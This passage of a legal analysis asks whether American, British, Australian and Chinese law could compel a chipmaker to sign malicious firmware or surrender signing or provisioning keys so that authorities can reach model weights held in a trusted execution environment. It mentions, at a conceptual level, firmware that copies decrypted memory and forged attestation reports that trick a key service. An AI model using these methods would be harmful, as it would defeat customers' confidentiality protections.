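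The argument about expressive choices would do little for a company that only has to sign finished firmware, so the company would have to rely on the claim about endorsement. A firmware signature is a calculation that a machine checks, so it looks more like a mechanical act than a statement. But the signature matters only because chips and customers treat it as proof of the vendor's approval.

### Judge Orenstein's refusal

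In 2016, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, did rule on Apple's duties in a different case, which involved an iPhone that drug enforcement agents had seized from a suspect named Jun Feng. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could get past the passcode without creating anything new. Apple had done this in at least 70 earlier cases, and it gave the agents suitable wording for the court order. But Orenstein declined to issue the order before hearing Apple's views, and Apple then opposed it.

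On 29 February 2016, less than two weeks after Pym's order in California, Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. He found that the order would assist the court's jurisdiction and be "necessary or appropriate", but would not be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Congress had considered legislation that would have given the government this power and had not adopted it. He reasoned that if the All Writs Act allowed courts to order anything that no law prohibited, it would give judges so much legislative power that the Act might be unconstitutional. He also thought it arguable that CALEA explicitly relieved Apple of any duty to help. Even if the All Writs Act did apply, he would have refused, because all three *New York Telephone* factors favoured Apple.

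This reasoning would apply more strongly to an order to write new software, since Apple only had to use an existing method on Feng's phone. Orenstein also understood that the dispute went beyond that phone. *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), an article by ZwillGen, a law firm that represented Apple, quotes him as asking whether the Act resolved "many others like it yet to come".

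In *The Government's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Application* (2016), the U.S. Department of Justice asked a higher judge in the same district to grant the order. It argued that Orenstein had misread a 1977 Supreme Court decision, which upheld compelled help with pen registers although Congress had not yet passed a law about them. In April somebody gave investigators the passcode, and the government dropped the request. Orenstein's opinion therefore stood without review, but a magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

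### Lavabit and the surrender of a key

Lavabit was a small American email service that advertised its security. In 2013 the FBI obtained a pen register order to collect details of one customer's email, such as senders and recipients. Lavabit encrypted its connections with customers, so the FBI also demanded the private key that protected those connections. The owner, Ladar Levison, objected that this key protected every customer's traffic, but the judge accepted the government's assurance that it would filter out everyone else's data. Levison at first supplied the key as a printout in tiny type, and the judge held him and the company in contempt. He then handed over a usable copy and shut the service down.

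In 2014 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the contempt penalties. The Justice Department cited this decision in the footnote about Apple's signing key, although the court had not decided whether the law allowed the government to demand such a key. Lavabit's lawyers argued on appeal that the pen register law did not extend that far, but Levison had not raised this argument before the trial judge. Appeals courts normally refuse to consider arguments first raised on appeal, and the Fourth Circuit saw no reason to make an exception.

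In *Lavabit*, a judge ordered a company to surrender a key that exposed all of its customers, and punished the company for resisting. The case doesn't establish that the order was lawful. It also involved laws about electronic communications, which fit an email service better than a company that makes processors.

### Assistance that disables a service

The Ninth Circuit set one limit on compelled assistance in *Company v. United States* (2003). The FBI wanted to listen to conversations inside a car through its built-in emergency and roadside assistance system. While the FBI was listening, the driver could not use the system normally, even in an emergency. Federal wiretap law requires companies to provide technical assistance with a minimum of interference to the customer's service, and the court held that disabling the service exceeded that minimum.

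This decision would give a chipmaker only limited help. It interpreted the wiretap law rather than the All Writs Act, although the order in *Mountain Bell* also required the telephone company to minimize interference with its service. Well-made malicious firmware would also not slow the server. The chipmaker could reply that confidentiality is the service its customer paid for, and that firmware that secretly copies protected memory destroys that confidentiality. This argument is reasonable, but it stretches a ruling about a system that stopped working.

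### The single-server case in an American court

Suppose an investigator has a warrant for the model weights on a server that an AI company rents, perhaps because a competitor has accused the company of stealing them. The investigator asks a judge to order the chipmaker to sign firmware that loads only on that server.

Necessity would probably be the hardest factor to satisfy. The AI company controls the weights, so the investigator could serve the warrant on it directly. To justify involving the chipmaker, the investigator would have to show that the AI company must not find out or that an American court could not reach it. The 1977 decision gives some support to the first reason, since the FBI needed the telephone company's help only to remain unnoticed. An agency that wanted the weights for its own use, with no crime to investigate, would have no warrant for an All Writs Act order to support.

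The chipmaker sold its processor to a server manufacturer and might never have heard of the AI company. But it controls the firmware and issues the certificates that the AI company's attestation checks rely on, so the government could reuse most of its argument about Apple's connection to Farook's phone. The cloud provider has an even closer connection because it operates the server. The investigator would probably also need an order against the provider to get the firmware installed.

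The burden would depend on who wrote the code. If the chipmaker's engineers had to write it, the company could repeat Apple's arguments about conscription and labour. If an agency supplied a finished build, the main burden would be the harm to customers' trust, which could be severe for a business that sells protection from the machine's own operator. But the government argued in 2016 that only the direct costs of compliance count.

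Apple's argument about endorsement would be stronger for a chipmaker than it was for Apple. Farook was dead, the phone's owner had agreed to the search, and Apple's software would not have deceived anyone. The AI company would be an active customer that had agreed to nothing, and the signature would be intended to make its security checks pass when they should fail. CALEA, however, would probably not help the chipmaker. The government argued in 2016 that the law's references to equipment manufacturers meant makers of carriers' transmission and switching equipment, and a server processor is further from that description than an iPhone.

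An investigator could avoid many of these arguments by asking for a key, such as the provisioning secret that Intel keeps for each chip. A demand for one chip's secret would be compelled disclosure, so a subpoena or search warrant might be enough without the All Writs Act. No engineer would have to write code, and Levison's objection about exposing every other customer would be weak. A firmware signing key is more like Lavabit's key because disclosing it would affect every chip that accepts it. If the vendor stores the key in a hardware security module that blocks its export, extracting it might require new technical work, and the demand would again be for compelled assistance.

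None of these cases settled whether the All Writs Act lets a court order a company to write new software, whether a signature alone is protected speech, or whether the government can take a key that protects people it is not investigating. None involved a company that supplied only a component of someone else's machine.

A court could also order a company to sign firmware without the public learning of it. In 2016 the U.S. Department of Justice referred to multiple unpublished orders that had required Apple to extract data from phones. Judges often issued such orders after hearing only from the government, and Apple had complied dozens of times before Orenstein, on his own initiative, asked whether the Act permitted such orders. If a chipmaker obeyed an order without contesting it, no judge would have to consider the arguments against it.

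## Foreign-intelligence directives and the CLOUD Act

Investigators using the All Writs Act must ask a judge for each piece of help. In 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs most foreign-intelligence surveillance inside the United States, gave intelligence agencies an easier route. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but companies that had already received demands under it must still obey them. An older part of FISA did not expire and may suit a demand on a chipmaker better. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law about data stored abroad, could give a state encrypted files it would need a chipmaker's help to open.

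### How a Section 702 directive works

Under the original FISA of 1978, the government must show a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, that each target is probably a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702 removed that step for foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), written for members of Congress, describes a yearly procedure:

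1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification describing the surveillance they plan. They attach rules for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and for searching the results.
2. The court reviews the certification and the rules. It either orders corrections or approves the surveillance for up to a year.
3. The agencies choose targets without returning to the court. Each target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be outside the country.
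4. The Attorney General and the Director send a directive to an electronic communication service provider (ECSP), the class of company that the law obliges to help.
5. The provider complies or asks the court to change or cancel the directive. If it refuses, the government can ask the court to compel it, and further refusal can be contempt.

The court therefore approves categories and rules. In January 2026, the four certifications covered foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and some kinds of drug trafficking, according to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), a statement to the Senate by a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article from a community news site.

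Most of this surveillance collects data that companies already have. An agency supplies an email address, for example, and the provider hands over the messages sent to and from it. But under the statute, a directive can require "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". That wording could cover assistance such as signing firmware, if the company is one that can receive directives.

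### The 2024 change to the definition of a provider

Until 2024, the definition of an electronic communication service provider (ECSP) covered telecommunications carriers, services that let users send or receive communications, and companies offering computer storage or processing to the public. It also covered any other communication service provider with access to communications in transit or in storage, and the officers, employees and agents of all these companies.

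In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). It extended foreign-intelligence directives to any other service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. RISAA also added "custodian" to the list of people who can receive a directive on a provider's behalf.

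The amendment followed rulings by the surveillance court and its appeals court that a company they did not publicly name was outside the old definition. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the company ran a data centre for cloud computing. The old definition covered companies that handled communications, which a business that mainly houses other companies' servers might not do.

Garland (2024), then Attorney General, told Senate leaders that the change was a "narrowly tailored" technical amendment. The Senate Intelligence Committee also called it a "technical modification" in its *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record. In a letter that Garland endorsed, the Justice Department promised to use the new clause only for the type of company in the court case. But Goitein told the Senate that the government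 could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

Both descriptions are fair, because the officials described how they intended to use the clause and Goitein described what it permits. A chipmaker would still have reason to worry about the wording, since a later Attorney General could abandon the promise without asking Congress.

### Whether a chipmaker fits

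The answer depends on what else the chipmaker does besides selling chips.

| Who the definition covers | A chipmaker that only sells chips | One that runs an attestation or update service | One that also rents out computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications carriers | No | No | No |
| Services that let users send or receive communications | No | Probably not | Possibly, depending on the product |
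| Public computer storage or processing | No | Possibly, if it checks attestation reports for customers | Yes |
| Other communication providers with access to communications | No | Probably not | Possibly, for its own customers' traffic |
| Other service providers with access to communications equipment (added in 2024) | Probably not | Arguably | Yes |
| Officers, employees, custodians and agents of any of these | Only if it works on a provider's behalf | Only if it works on a provider's behalf | Its own staff, and possibly the company when it works for another provider |

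A company that only sells chips has a good case for being outside the definition. The 2024 clause requires access to the server, and a company that supplies a product usually cannot connect to the server it ends up in after the sale. The government could argue, as it did about Apple, that a signing key gives the company continuing control over the machine, but controlling which software the server will accept is different from having access to it. The company's case would be weaker if its engineers maintained equipment inside a cloud provider's data centre, where they might count as the provider's agents.

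A chipmaker that runs an attestation or update service is a service provider in the ordinary sense of the words. The 2024 clause also doesn't specify whose equipment the company must have access to. AMD's certificate servers send and store data, and federal law defines electronic communications broadly enough to include almost any transfer of data. On a literal reading, those servers alone would bring AMD within the clause. Critics complain that the same reading would cover almost any company with a website.

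According to the Congressional Research Service, people who consider the amendment modest argue that a company must still be able to acquire the communications of foreigners abroad before it can receive a directive. A certificate server handles certificate requests and never receives a customer's prompts or model weights. The government could reply that Section 702 permits collection "with the assistance of" a provider, so the chipmaker could sign the firmware while the cloud operator collected the data. If a court accepted that argument, the chipmaker's inability to read the data would not protect it from a directive.

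A chipmaker that rents out computing, as Nvidia has done through DGX Cloud, is plainly a provider for the customers who rent from it. Whether a directive could then also apply to the department that signs firmware for machines that others own is less clear. The definition describes companies rather than activities, which favours the government. But courts interpreting the same terms in the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on access to customers' data, have often asked what role a company played in the particular communication. The chipmaker would have no role in communications on a server that belongs to another cloud provider.

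In the single-server case, the AI company's nationality matters as much as the chipmaker's business. Section 702 forbids targeting Americans, and FISA counts a company incorporated in the United States as an American. The government therefore cannot use Section 702 to obtain an American developer's weights unless its real target is someone else. A foreign developer that rents an American server could be a target, since FISA's definition of a person includes companies. The government would still have to connect the weights to one of its certifications, which would be easier if the developer were a laboratory tied to a foreign government than if it were a private start-up.

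### What officials have said about encryption

In 2017 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether the government could use Section 702 to make a provider "circumvent or weaken" encryption. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the government had not so far asked the surveillance court to order a provider to alter the encryption in its products or services.

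The journalist Charlie Savage noted in *702 nuggets* that this left open whether agencies had asked providers for such changes without going to court. The surveillance blog emptywheel pointed out in *"Circumventing" Encryption Is Different Than "Weakening" or "Altering" It* (2017) that the reply addressed altering encryption but not circumventing it.

The second gap is important for trusted hardware because protected data can be exposed without altering any encryption. Firmware can copy a virtual machine's memory after the processor has decrypted it, and a forged attestation report can cause a key management service to release a key. Officials could have truthfully given the same reply even if agencies had been using both methods. That doesn't show that agencies were using them, and the reply covers only the years up to 2017.

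Techdirt's *Intelligence Director Says Gov't Can Demand Encryption Backdoors* (2017) reported that the government neither asks the court to approve the method of assistance nor gives it the details. A judge would examine the method only if a company challenged the directive or refused to obey it. Wyden objected to this arrangement at the time, according to emptywheel's *Yup the Government Is Secretly Fighting the Crypto Wars* (2017).

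### The lapse and the debate over restoring the law

RISAA had set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 12 June, then let it lapse along with the rest of FISA's Title VII. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders, authorisations and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court can still enforce them, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.

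The latest court approval is classified, but *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office, quotes a letter in which two senators date the opinion and order to 17 March 2026. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

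A provider that stopped cooperating now would probably lose in court. Section 702's predecessor expired in February 2008 while Yahoo was resisting a directive issued under it. The surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce the directive because the transition rules had kept the directive in effect. The appeals court affirmed without discussing that point.

It is harder to say whether the government could send a chipmaker its first directive during this period. The transition rules preserve both the directives already issued and the yearly authorisation. The government could argue that preserving the authorisation also preserves the power to issue new directives under it. A chipmaker could answer that Congress meant to protect only existing arrangements.

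Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach an extension to the annual defence bill. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress announced that it and 26 other groups had signed a letter opposing the plan. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not restored the law, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported no decision on including it in the defence bill.

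Most of the public argument is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement would make no difference to a chipmaker, but the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Wyden and three other senators from both parties introduced in March 2026, would. It would require the government to show that any technical assistance is necessary, narrowly tailored, and not an undue burden on the provider or on customers who are not targets. A provider would not have to comply unless the court had explicitly approved the method and sent the provider an order describing it.

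Under those rules, a demand for a general firmware signing key would be hard to defend, because the key would expose every customer whose chips accept it. A demand for a build that loads on only one server might be allowed. The bill would also repeal the 2024 addition to the definition of a provider, cancel directives that depended on it, and extend Section 702 to April 2030. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee. A House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 without changes.

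### What FISA still allows without Section 702

Title I of FISA, the original 1978 procedure for electronic surveillance, has no expiry date. The government must show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the place or facility under surveillance.

This makes Title I harder to use than Section 702, but Title I covers more kinds of helper. The court can order a communications carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" to provide the information, facilities or technical assistance that the surveillance requires. The company doesn't have to be an ECSP, so most of the analysis in the table above doesn't apply. The company must keep the surveillance secret and interfere as little as possible with the target's service, and the government pays it for its help. If the target's behaviour might prevent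 the government from identifying the right helper in advance, the order can also cover people it doesn't name.

A chipmaker could argue that "other specified person" means someone with a closer connection to the target. The nearest guidance comes from the Ninth Circuit's 2003 decision about listening through a car's emergency system. The wiretap law in that case had a similar list ending in "other person". The court read the phrase to cover a company that provides some service to the target and is uniquely placed to help with the interception. A chipmaker is uniquely placed because nobody else can sign its firmware. It is less clear that the chipmaker provides a service to the AI company if it has only sold a processor to a server manufacturer, but issuing the certificates that the AI company checks looks much more like a service.

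Title I mainly concerns communications and monitoring. For weights held in a server's memory or storage, the government might use FISA's separate procedure for physical searches, which covers examining property by technical means. Like Title I, that procedure requires a court order for each target and allows the court to order help from an "other specified person".

There is some precedent for demanding new technical work under FISA. According to emptywheel, the government ordered Yahoo in 2015 to scan all its users' email for a particular signature. Emptywheel also explains that the FISA court examines access more closely for individual orders than for Section 702. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had built custom software for the scan without telling its security team, which at first thought the software was the work of hackers. Yahoo complied without challenging the order, so the case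 does not establish that the company was legally required to do the work.

In the single-server case, the government would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would protect most American developers. Goitein explains that for Americans, being such an agent generally involves possible crimes such as espionage or terrorism, so an ordinary AI company would not qualify merely because its model was valuable. The definitions are much broader for foreigners, and a laboratory that a foreign government directs and controls would be a plausible target. If the court accepted that the laboratory qualified, the chipmaker might have little left to argue except that signing malicious firmware goes beyond technical assistance.

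The government has two other options, but neither suits a demand on a chipmaker. The Attorney General can authorise some surveillance of foreign governments without a court order, but can direct only communications carriers to help with it. Agencies can also collect much foreign intelligence overseas without involving the surveillance court. According to the Congressional Research Service, two senators urged the administration in June 2026 to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by Title VII. Such an order could tell agencies what to collect, but without a supporting statute it would give them no obvious power to make a private company sign anything.

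### What the CLOUD Act adds

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which the company stored in Ireland. Microsoft challenged the warrant, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that a warrant under the Stored Communications Act did not cover data stored abroad. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in March 2018. The act requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States.

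The CLOUD Act did not create a new kind of warrant, and investigators must still meet the requirements of the older law. It applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, which FISA's definition also includes. Congress added the 2024 clause about access to equipment to FISA's definition but not to the CLOUD Act, so a company that only sells chips is outside the Act. Keeping device secrets in another country would still not make them safe, because American courts were enforcing subpoenas for companies' own records abroad long before 2018.

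In the single-server case, a warrant could require the cloud provider to hand over the AI company's stored files, even from a data centre in another country. If the AI company had encrypted the weights properly, the provider could hand over only the ciphertext, not the key. The CLOUD Act does not require the provider to break into the TEE, or a chipmaker to sign firmware that would do so.

The ciphertext is more useful to a state that can also compel the chipmaker. A state with a surrendered attestation key still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, which it could obtain from the cloud provider under the CLOUD Act. A separate order under the All Writs Act or FISA could demand the chip's provisioning secret from the chipmaker. Each company could then truthfully say that it had not decrypted anything, and a judge considering one order might not see the other. Investigators would probably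 need a further warrant to send a forged attestation report to the developer's key management service, since neither company's compliance would authorise them to deceive the developer.

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which a foreign government can send orders directly to American providers. An agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022, and one with Australia in January 2024. Orders under these agreements must concern serious crime and cannot target Americans or people in the United States. A British order could not be used to obtain an American developer's model weights, but it might reach files that a developer in a third country kept with an American cloud provider.

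Congress made CLOUD Act agreements neutral on encryption, so they can neither require providers to be capable of decrypting data nor prevent them from decrypting it. A foreign government that wants to compel decryption must therefore rely on its own law. Britain and Australia both have laws that let them demand technical help.

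## Capability notices in the United Kingdom and Australia

American judges have had to rely on a 1789 statute to decide whether they can make a company write software. The British and Australian parliaments addressed the question in legislation that lets a minister give a company a capability notice. It is less certain whether the British power covers chipmakers, or whether an Australian ban on general weaknesses would stop a demand aimed at one chip.

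### What a British notice can require

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a technical capability notice to a telecommunications operator or to a company that plans to become one. The minister must consider the notice necessary to ensure that the operator could help with warrants and authorisations under the Act, and its requirements proportionate. Even with a notice in place, the authorities need a warrant or authorisation each time they want data.

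Parliament widened the necessity test in 2024, so a minister can now give one operator a notice to ensure that another operator could help. If a chipmaker counts as an operator, the minister could order it to keep a signing procedure ready so that a cloud provider could carry out a warrant.

The minister must choose obligations from a list in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. For interception, an operator may have to start handing over communications within one working day of receiving a warrant. It may also have to remove encryption that it applied, or that somebody applied on its behalf, "where reasonably practicable". It can instead let the warrant holder remove the encryption, which might mean handing over a key.

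In the single-server case, the AI company encrypted its stored weights itself, so this obligation would not make the cloud provider decrypt them. The memory encryption inside a TEE is harder to classify, because the chip applies it on a machine the provider operates, for a customer who is paying to keep the provider out. The government could argue that the encryption is applied on the provider's behalf if the provider sells it as a feature.

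Another part of the list, on equipment interference (the Act's term for hacking computers and phones), is closer to signing firmware. Under *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, an operator may have to maintain "the capability for interference with equipment" and develop or modify any systems needed for it. A standing procedure for signing official firmware at short notice would fit this description well.

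### Approval, review and reach abroad

The Home Secretary must consult the company first and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. The commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions on necessity and proportionality by the standards of judicial review, rather than making the decision afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the head of the commissioners, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide instead.

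A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds requirements to it, and either step needs a commissioner's approval. The government must contribute something towards the company's costs, but it decides how much.

A company that objects can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary, who must consult a technical board and a commissioner. The Home Secretary can then confirm or change the notice only with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval. The company need not comply during the review, but since 2024 it must not make changes that would reduce its ability to help. A chipmaker might therefore have to postpone a redesign that would stop its update system from signing a build for a single chip. Another 2024 change lets the Home Secretary, without a judge's approval, require a company that has already given help under the Act to warn the government before making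 specified kinds of changes.

Notices can go to companies abroad and can require work abroad. But section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets British courts enforce a notice against a company outside the country only if the notice relates to interception or to communications data, such as records of who contacted whom. It does not cover equipment interference (hacking). A notice requiring AMD's American parent company to maintain a signing procedure for hacking warrants would formally bind the company, but the Home Secretary could not use this section to get an injunction against it. The government could try to present the same work as support for interception, but that argument would fit customers' prompts, which are communications, better than model weights.

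### Whether a chip designer is a telecommunications operator

*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act defines its terms broadly. A telecommunications operator is anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is in the UK or controlled from it. The 2024 changes added systems located entirely abroad that another company uses to serve people in the UK. A telecommunication system is any system, including its apparatus, that exists to help transmit communications, which include signals between machines.

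Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that other companies license and build into chips. On an ordinary reading, this makes it a supplier to operators rather than an operator, because a design is not a system and Arm doesn't control the servers that contain its licensees' chips. The government could point out that a system includes its apparatus, and that a processor is apparatus, but it would still have to show that Arm provides the system as well as a design for one of its parts. A notice would often achieve little anyway, because chipmakers normally hold the signing keys. Arm could weaken a design before licensing it, but a minister would struggle to show that it was proportionate to put a flaw in every licensee's products.

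A firm that runs an attestation service is easier to fit into the Act's definition. It answers requests over the internet, including some from people in the UK. The definition covers services that include "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications", and a firm that receives signed reports and sends back verdicts plausibly does this. The firm could reply, also plausibly, that it takes part in those exchanges and does not provide a system for other people's messages.

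Even if the firm is an operator, the regulations exempt it from the interception and hacking obligations unless it serves, or intends to serve, more than 10,000 persons. A certificate service used only by cloud companies and large business customers might stay below that number.

A second power in the Act, the national security notice, could suit a British company better. The Home Secretary can use it to make a telecommunications operator in the UK take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. These can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". The minister does not have to choose from the list in the regulations, but a commissioner must again approve the notice. The notice's main purpose cannot be to make the operator do something that requires a warrant, so the government could not simply use a notice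 to avoid getting a warrant for the AI company's server.

### Apple's notices

Apple's iCloud service stores people's files, photographs and phone backups. Customers who turn on its Advanced Data Protection feature keep the encryption keys for most of this data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read it or hand over a readable copy. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to make such data accessible. The campaign group Privacy International says in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that reports described the notice as covering users worldwide.

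Apple announced on 24 February that it was withdrawing the feature from UK users. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that Apple appeared to have effectively complied with the notice by doing this. But if the notice applied worldwide, withdrawing the feature in one country would have met only part of it.

The US government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, and President Trump likened the demand to things one hears about China. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to American citizens' data.

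The Financial Times then reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September covering only British users. Privacy International notes that nobody outside the case knows whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the US administration was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order. If these reports are right, American pressure changed whose data the notice covered but did not stop Britain from demanding the capability. An American chipmaker could expect similar help from Washington if a British notice threatened American customers, and perhaps less if it threatened only British ones.

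Apple challenged the power in early 2025 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The judges in the case, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), write that the tribunal dismissed that claim because circumstances had changed, and that Apple brought a second one in July 2026. The groups Privacy International and Liberty, along with two individuals, have a claim of their own. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, but it has not yet decided whether the notice was lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

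The government defends the power by comparing it with ordinary searches. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". By the government's account, Apple has helped the police for years and the notice only requires it to remain able to do so. The spokesperson added that the government never has direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions.

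Privacy International replies that a company cannot weaken encryption for some users without creating weak points that hackers may exploit. It also expects other governments to make the same demand once one succeeds.

Comparing the warrant to a search is fair, because a warrant names a target. The comparison fits the notice less well. Searching one house doesn't require every other householder to use a weaker lock, but every British user lost the option of Advanced Data Protection, including people who will never be named in a warrant.

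The government's claim that it is only preserving an ability would be stronger against a chipmaker, which can already sign any firmware, than against Apple, which had designed a feature so that it could not help. Apple could also avoid the demand by switching off a feature in one country and telling its customers. A chipmaker cannot withdraw the protection built into servers it has already sold, except perhaps by refusing to certify chips in British data centres, and customers would soon notice that their attestation checks were failing.

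### Australia's three grades

Australia's parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act in December 2018. Its main powers over companies are now in Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (2025), which sets out three grades of demand.

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
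| Who can issue it | The heads of three intelligence agencies; police and other law enforcement chiefs | The head of the domestic security agency, ASIO; police and other law enforcement chiefs | The Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's approval |
| What it can seek | Help now, or preparation to help later | Help that the company is already able to give | Help that the company may first have to build the means to give |
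| Outside checks | A watchdog must receive notice within seven days | The federal police commissioner reviews notices from state police | If the company asks, a retired senior judge and a technical expert assess it |

Unlike the British system, the Australian one does not require a judge to approve a compulsory notice in advance, although the company can challenge the notice in court. Law enforcement agencies can use the powers only for offences that carry at least three years in prison. They still need a warrant to obtain any data that would require one without a notice.

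A chipmaker would have little hope of arguing that the Act does not apply to it. The Act covers companies that make or supply components for customer equipment, and those that make data processing devices, if the products are likely to be used in Australia. It also covers companies that develop or update software for computers likely to connect to an Australian network, which would include firmware. An attestation service would probably qualify too, because the Act covers providers of services that support online services with Australian users. If a foreign company has no office or agent in Australia, an agency can serve it at any Australian address where it does business.

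The help listed in the Act includes removing a company's own encryption, installing software, and assisting access to a data processing device. It also includes concealing covert work, but not by "making a false or misleading statement". A chipmaker could argue that giving a malicious build an ordinary version number is such a statement, if the chipmaker knows the number will appear in attestation reports. The agency could answer that the restriction applies only to the item about concealment, and that signing firmware comes under a different item.

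The published figures suggest that agencies mostly request help rather than order it. iTnews' *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year* reported 11 uses in 2019–20, the first full year. InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases* reported 30 uses in 2021–22 and 66 in 2022–23, all 66 of them voluntary requests. The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) counts 60 requests in 2023–24 and 58 in 2024–25. New South Wales police made 43 of the 58, and the most common subject was homicide.

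The Australian Federal Police issued two compulsory assistance notices in 2023–24. These were its first, and only New South Wales police had used the compulsory powers before then, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*. No agency reported an assistance notice in 2024–25, and the Attorney-General issued no capability notices for law enforcement in either year. These figures exclude the intelligence agencies, which would be the most likely to want a chipmaker's signature.

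The preference for requests should not reassure a chipmaker's customers much. A company that receives a request knows that a compulsory notice could follow. If it agrees, the Act protects it from civil liability for complying, so an AI company that later discovered the malicious firmware might be unable to sue the chipmaker in Australia.

### Whether firmware for one chip is a systemic weakness

The Act forbids agencies to request or require a "systemic weakness" under any of the three grades. According to the Department of Home Affairs, agencies also cannot stop a company from fixing vulnerabilities or make it build a decryption capability.

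A "systemic weakness" is narrower than the phrase suggests, because it must affect "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness selectively introduced to technology connected with a particular person. That technology can be a single data processing device the person uses, even indirectly, or one software update on one computer. Firmware that loads only on the AI company's server fits this exclusion almost exactly.

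Section 317ZG, which contains the ban, limits the exclusion. Even a targeted weakness is unlawful if it is likely to jeopardise information that somebody else holds, by creating a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access it. The malicious build might pass this test if the AI company has the whole server to itself, but if other customers share the machine, an intruder who found the build might be able to use it to reach their data too.

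The chipmaker could also invoke the ban on building a decryption capability. The agency could answer that firmware which copies memory after the processor has decrypted it does not decrypt anything, though the chipmaker could fairly reply that the result is the same. The agency could weaken this objection by writing the firmware itself and asking only for a signature. The chipmaker can already sign firmware, so an assistance notice would be enough. The agency would then not need the Attorney-General, and the chipmaker would have no right to the independent assessment.

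The other acts would be less likely to pass. Weakening the key generator in every new chip affects a whole class of technology, as does surrendering a signing key that all those chips accept. Even a demand for a single chip's provisioning secret could put many customers at risk. They accept attestation reports from any genuine chip, so anyone who stole the secret from the agency could deceive all of them. Such a demand might therefore be unlawful in Australia even where a demand for firmware that runs only on that chip would be lawful.

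## Chinese intelligence, cryptography and vulnerability-reporting laws

China's National Intelligence Law gives everyone a general duty to help the intelligence services but, unlike British and Australian law, doesn't list the kinds of technical help the government can demand. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty could include building a backdoor. Separate rules from 2021 may matter as much to a chipmaker, because they give the government early notice of flaws in a vendor's products, and the right flaw would let it compromise a product without the vendor's signature.

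### The duty to support intelligence work

The National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017, the day after China's legislature adopted it. It covers the intelligence arms of the military, the police and the state security authorities. Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to help with state intelligence work, as the law provides, and to keep secret what they learn about it.

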